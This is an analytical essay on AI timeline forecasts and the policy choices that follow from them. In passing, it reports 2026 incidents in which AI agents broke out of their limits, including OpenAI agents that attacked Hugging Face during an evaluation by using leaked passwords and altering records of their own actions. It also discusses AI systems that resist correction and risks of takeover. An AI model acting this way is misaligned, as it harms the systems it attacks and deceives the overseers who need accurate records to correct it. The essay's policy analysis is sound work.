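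The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as mass death or widespread misery, at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent.

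Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants were more willing to follow such arguments and started from the comparison with displaced species. One of the most informative cruxes was whether other members of a person's own group would change their minds. That could be conformity, but it is also sensible to take notice when people whose reasoning you trust have learned something alarming.

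### Two scenarios from the inside view

The tournament's forecasts were short answers to fixed questions. Daniel Kokotajlo has instead written full year-by-year scenarios of the future, which allow more tests of a causal model but are harder to score.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* appeared on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted widespread excitement about chatbots, training runs costing $100 million or more and American controls on the export of AI chips. It also predicted that AI would match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in 2022. It predicted a much larger role for AI propaganda than has emerged, and a headline on the blog Second Thoughts refers to an acknowledgement that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

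This is an impressive record for a scenario covering five years of an unfamiliar technology. However, people remember it because it did well, and many others from that time have been forgotten, so its success is better evidence of Kokotajlo's forecasting skill than of the reliability of detailed scenarios in general.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over its own research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The scenario drew on trend extrapolation, war games and expert advice. The year in the title was the single most likely one, though many readers took it as a prediction. The team's median forecasts were later, and Kokotajlo's had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*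 (2026), co-author Lifland explains that the team accepted unlikely details so that the scenario would make specific claims people could examine.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year with events:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on a standard coding benchmark, mid-2025** | 85% | 74.5% |
| **OpenAI's annual rate of revenue, end of 2025** | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
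| **OpenAI valued at $500 billion** | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent using data up to July 2026. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find regular users.

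The overall figure depends on how the measures are grouped. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent for the first year. One measure, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, because the curve in the original graph contained an error. Second Thoughts raised the more serious problem that the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and its authors estimated that this effect had reached only 17 percent of what they predicted. Revenue and data centre construction had pulled the average up.

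### Revisions in both directions

That criticism was fair early in 2026, but the measure it focused on changed sharply later that year. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic implied that AI had sped up research there to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

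Kokotajlo's median forecasts show how far the team's expectations have moved, though only forecasts for the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 |
| **February 2025** | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 |
| **August 2025** | Artificial general intelligence | End of 2029 |
| **About December 2025** | AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its programmers | Late 2029 |
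| **April 2026** | The same | Mid-2028 |
| **August 2026** | AI that could replace the world's best AI researchers | About the end of 2028 |
| **November 2026** | The same | 2027 |

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the forecasters as backpedalling when their dates were moving later. Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it, so revisions in both directions are a better sign than years of revisions in the same direction. But a median that moves by two years and then returns is much less precise than the scenario's title makes it look.

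Others who reason from the details of AI systems have also made errors, though not always the same ones. FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman programming to take about three times as long as the other contributors expected. Its longer forecast seemed sound in October 2025 but less so a year later. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts appear in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, found that he had underestimated AI's ability to complete large software projects whose results are easy to check. He raised his forecast for such projects, but expected AI to continue to do much worse when it had to succeed nine times out of ten.

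By November 2026, everyone who signed the update expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

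Tadepalli (2026), who had largely confirmed METR's findings before having second thoughts, points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied AI's contribution to AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything, because it may require data from outside the laboratory. METR's report contains no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. His point about what METR studied is hard to dispute, and it means the forecast for AI research in 2027 has better support than the forecast for superintelligence.

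### The expert panel of 2026

A larger group gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters in April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

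The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2039. A forecaster with the experts' median answers would therefore put the overall chance of it by 2050 at 40 percent, which is half of 80 percent.

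These forecasts and the AI Futures Project's are even further apart than the dates suggest, since surpassing top experts is harder than surpassing a 90th-percentile professional. Some of the gap comes from what the panel was asked and when. Its milestone required the AI to be on sale at a reasonable price, and it answered months before METR's report. The panel was also predicting what its own members would agree on, which may lag behind events. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had earlier corrected a mistake about a question of this sort in its first report on the panel.

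The panel's short-run forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, as well-informed people had in 2022. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

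Panellists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that Nate Silver devised, in effect picking a reference class for it. Experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of ranking with electricity, 24 percent with agriculture and 11 percent with the rise of humans. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their ratings since the previous summer, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

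### From the speed of AI to the danger of AI

One common use of the outside view is to discount claims about AI because earlier claims were hype. People who did that in 2022 predicted the speed of AI progress less accurately than people who took the technology's details seriously. The forecasting record isn't evidence against extending trends, though, since a trend line was hard to beat in the tournament and Kokotajlo and his colleagues rely on trends themselves.

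The sceptics were wrong about the speed of AI progress, but that was not the main reason for their low estimates of risk. The tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 rose from 0.38 to 1 percent, still a third of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement was about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it, which none of the 38 scored questions tested.

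Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the question either. Sceptics who put the risk at 0.12 percent gave this outcome a probability of 99.88 percent, while worried forecasters who put the risk at 20 percent gave it 80 percent. It would therefore favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1, less than any one of the four AI results favoured the experts. Evidence from AI systems themselves could distinguish better between the two views. The sceptics of 2023 had said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would shift their views, and agents broke out of their limits in 2026. But hardly anyone had published probabilities for such incidents beforehand, so few forecasts can be scored.

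It is also hard to attribute the results of a method's supporters to the method itself. The worried participants in 2023 relied on a reference class, past cases of species being displaced, while some sceptics relied on causal reasoning about how hard it would be to kill everyone. To compare the methods, forecasters would have to record which one they used for each forecast before the outcome was known.

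More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. The question about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown will also be resolved by then, and it is more closely related to alignment than any question scored so far.

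## Deciding what to do while the question is open

Governments have to decide how to treat AI before anyone knows whose forecasts are right, and leaving companies alone is one of the options. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent disputes about AI policy to a disagreement over whether AI is a normal technology.

Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology. New technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs and create others, and cause accidents until regulators catch up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. Lockpickers and locksmiths have competed for centuries without destroying the world. But Thompson thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that its developers didn't foresee. He writes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter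 jets and coronaviruses". He concludes that AI is abnormal, which justifies extraordinary regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson hadn't said exactly what would count as extraordinary, so they proposed three features:

1. The measure is precautionary. It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before the harm has occurred.
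2. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Measures can have these features to different degrees, and the more a measure has them, the stronger the justification it needs. A measure is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive one could deal with the same risk. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest measure, and they see some value in voluntary agreements to test models before release.

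Their definition suits misuse better than misalignment. If a terrorist plans an attack with a chatbot's help, the terrorist is responsible, and restricting the chatbot's developer burdens someone other than the terrorist. But nobody outside OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. When the danger comes from the system itself, its developer is responsible, so limiting what developers may build is less extraordinary than it would be for misuse.

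### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means restricting who can obtain a technology in order to limit harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They don't claim that slow diffusion will protect people from misuse, since attackers don't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators.

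They expect nonproliferation to fail because rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that tried anyway to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to add a new restriction each time an old one stopped working. It might start by restricting chip exports, then ban the release of model weights, limit paid access to the best models, license every new model and finally control where researchers can work. The next powerful digital technology would raise the same fears, so the government might never give these powers up.

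Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of such restrictions to say where they would stop. The request is fair, but controls don't always grow. Their own essay recounts how the US government eventually dropped most of its restrictions on encryption. Their more convincing objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on that barrier would have no other defence ready.

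People who think AI is unprecedented can share these doubts. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that some future AI may not be controllable. It also argues that AI's risks come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, whereas nonproliferation and arms control were designed for distinct technologies and actors.

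### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan would invest instead in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Their main example is computer security. In 2000, a 15-year-old in Canada disrupted the websites of Yahoo, Amazon and eBay. Companies paid people to report security flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and became better at distributing fixes, and governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers.

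Engineers also built fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have long worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of internet attacks were painful and that government action might have reduced the damage. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk unless someone pays to defend them.

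For biological attacks, they would concentrate on the steps after someone has obtained information from AI. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to get past both to find gaps. These measures would help even if AI played no part in the attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and local services to work together, which the US federal government is not good at organising. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, so anyone who doubts that governments could enforce nonproliferation should also doubt that they would deliver resilience. Resilience also imposes no costs on AI companies, while hospitals and taxpayers would pay to defend themselves against risks that those companies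 help to create.

If governments neglect resilience, they may end up with the restrictions Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects today's dangerous capabilities to reach consumer hardware eventually unless someone intervenes. He thinks that security officials will find this intolerable and that many other people will find the likely interventions almost as bad.

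### Would a few months help?

Kapoor and Narayanan treat a delay of a few months as a small benefit, but its value depends on what people do with the time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Like them, she rejects nonproliferation, and she thinks making the most of these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian. If a company found that its new model could break into hospital software, for instance, a few months might be enough to fix the worst flaws before criminals had a similar model, but would not be enough to replace all the hospitals' old equipment.

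Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The two approaches work better together, because a delay makes preparation easier but is wasted if nobody prepares. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to measures that change what AI systems can do.

### Systems that resist correction

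Resilience generally works by limiting the damage, finding out what went wrong and fixing it, so it requires people to survive the first failure and the fix to keep working. Some defences would still help against a misaligned AI system. For example, a DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order stops an AI agent as well as a terrorist. But a system that interfered with the people repairing the damage, or found a way round each repair, would undermine this process.

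Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, warns that describing software in human terms distorts policy. News reports about the Hugging Face attack referred to "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", when the agents had collected leaked passwords and altered records of their actions. Sinha's plainer description is more useful to an engineer, but the behaviour it describes is still a problem. "Resisting correction" can also be put plainly, to mean that unwanted behaviour comes back in another form after developers restrict or retrain a system. Researchers can test for that without deciding whether the system has intentions.

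Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND makes a broader case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that "normal accidents" are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, however good the safety devices. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common, and argues that a country that recovers well could eventually gain more from AI than one that developed it first. His four scenarios all fall between extreme abundance and human extinction, so they support resilience against a wide range of harms but do not cover the worst case.

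### How likely must the danger be?

A simple calculation helps to show why people disagree about whether to intervene. Let *p* be the chance that AI breaks with precedent and causes a disaster unless someone intervenes, *B* the loss that the intervention would avert in that case, and *C* its cost if AI would have been safe anyway. Intervening is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

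p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 99 and C is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1 percent. But if the intervention works only one time in ten, the average loss averted falls to 9.9, and the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 10.9, or about 9 percent. In the table, the possible loss stays at 99 and the other numbers vary.

| How often the intervention works | Cost | Intervene if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 1 | 1% |
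| **Half the time** | 1 | 2% |
| **One time in ten** | 1 | 9% |
| **Always** | 10 | 9% |
| **One time in ten** | 10 | 50% |
| **One time in ten** | 0.1 | 1% |

Two officials who both put p at 5 percent will disagree about whether to adopt a restriction costing 1 if one thinks it would always work and the other thinks companies would evade it nine times out of ten. But even if one official puts p at 2 percent and another puts it at 40 percent, both should support the cheap measure in the last row and reject the expensive, unreliable one above it.

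The formula leaves out what the intervention costs if AI breaks with precedent. This makes little difference when the cost is small, but an expensive, unreliable measure would cost 10 to avert an average loss of 9.9. If the measure costs that much whether or not AI breaks with precedent, it is never worthwhile.

Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to nonproliferation bear on every part of this calculation. They think catastrophe is unlikely, expect restrictions to work for only a few months, and count the loss of liberty as a large harm. They also think resilience could avert part of the loss from a catastrophe without restrictions. If it averted half the loss, a restriction that did 1 unit of harm and worked one time in ten would have a threshold of about 17 percent instead of 9. If resilience averted none of the loss from a system that resisted correction, the threshold would return to 9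 percent.

A low estimate of the risk doesn't settle what to do either. The sceptics in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues ended with a median of 0.12 percent. At that level, an intervention is worthwhile if the average loss it would avert, were catastrophe otherwise certain, is more than about 830 times the loss it would cause. At the worried participants' 20 percent, it needs to be only more than five times as large. Someone who considers extinction thousands of times worse than a delay in AI progress could therefore accept the sceptics' figure and still favour a delay that was likely to work.

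However, large stakes can't justify a measure that makes a disaster more likely. If a restriction moved AI development from careful companies to careless ones, a higher probability of disaster would strengthen the case against it. People who want governments to act therefore need evidence both that AI is dangerous and that a particular intervention would reduce the danger.

### Acting before the effects are known

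The calculation assumes governments decide once, but they can also wait and learn more. David Collingridge described the difficulty with waiting, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

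Refiners, for example, began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. Some doctors warned that it was poisonous, but nobody could yet measure what decades of exhaust fumes would do to children. By the time researchers had better evidence, refineries and car engines had been designed for leaded petrol, and the United States took about two decades to phase it out. Collingridge recommended choosing options that people could monitor and easily correct if they turned out to be mistakes.

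AI makes some parts of the dilemma worse. Developers may discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and once they release its weights they can't take them back. If AI progress speeds up, institutions will have less time to prevent a danger after learning about it. Unlike leaded petrol, an AI system might also resist attempts to correct it, in which case people could lose control of it even before society had come to depend on it.

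Other parts of the dilemma are easier with AI. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can change or withdraw it in a day, while replacing a country's cars takes many years. The incidents of 2026 also revealed some of the dangers before those dangers had caused very serious harm. The dilemma is therefore most serious for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model or letting AI run its own development without supervision.

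Governments can prepare before they know which forecasts are right. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, and that delay has risks too. It assumes there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and recommends building the institutions needed to govern it. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends developing the capacity to notice new risks, change policy quickly and respond to serious incidents.

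*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours slowing the riskiest AI research but expresses uncertainty about whether the benefits would outweigh the costs. It would target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The think tank IFP wants the government to fund research on verification and a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully check. The data centre would waste some money if nobody ever agreed to limit AI, but without the technology to check compliance, an agreement might be impossible when people wanted one.

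### Proposals that make sense on both views

Some current proposals would be useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or unprecedented, while others depend heavily on which view is right.

| Proposal | If AI remains an ordinary technology | If AI breaks with precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency, audits and incident reports** | Help regulators, courts and insurers | Could reveal loss of control early |
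| **Resilience** | Protects against hackers and epidemics | Limits some harm and gains time |
| **Shared limits on capability** | Delay some benefits | Give researchers time if companies comply |
| **Permanent ban on superintelligence** | Gives up large benefits | Prevents the danger if other countries comply |

Both sides accept transparency, auditing and legal protection for researchers who look for safety problems, but Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action on these measures as of May 2026. Incident reporting belongs on the same list because both sides need to know how often control fails. It would supply the missing evidence for the continuity hypothesis, which depends on people noticing small failures before large ones.

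Lawfare points out that rules aimed at the release of AI systems miss some of the most serious risks, which may come from companies' internal use of them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so an auditor who examined only finished products would have missed the attack. Audits would need to cover models in training and testing, and companies would need deadlines for reporting incidents.

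### Limits on how capable AI becomes

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want the limits shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

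They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before in an article that gave the company's own figures. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model might have a perplexity of 5. A limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commentator from METR who prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

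On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki's article with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a perplexity limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. This later stage of training, used to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems, doesn't affect the original model's perplexity.

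Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to them, especially if they put all their effort into methods the limit doesn't cover.

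The proposal also lacks the parts that would make it binding. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

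Downes is too dismissive, because the principle that companies must show they have safeguards could still be useful. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition makes sense on both views. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a single scale of intelligence, so they have reason to doubt any limit based on one number, but monitoring is central to their plan for keeping AI under control. People who expect superintelligence have even more reason to want the condition, along with an independent body to check that it is met.

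### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prefer a legal ban. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek similar bans abroad. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

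The bill is strongly precautionary by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition. Congress would have to pass it, so it would not bypass the normal process. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Developers would be responsible for a system that escaped their control, but the bill would also apply to people who merely fund or possess a prohibited system.

The definitions in Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence may be too broad. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. It would ban any system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do that. If so, a law meant to stop a future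 danger would impose most of its burdens immediately, including on people who use AI for ordinary work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country. In the decision example, a pause that ends when researchers understand alignment better sacrifices less than a permanent ban if AI proves safe, and a government can correct it more easily. But it would still involve significant losses, and its benefits would depend on whether developers in other countries also paused.

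In November 2026, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, and said it might attract Republican support. Its target is closer to what Kaplan wants to prevent and to what Narayanan suggested regulating in September. But the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A narrower law would have to distinguish AI that helps engineers write code, which is already routine, from AI that develops its successors without enough human supervision to stop it.
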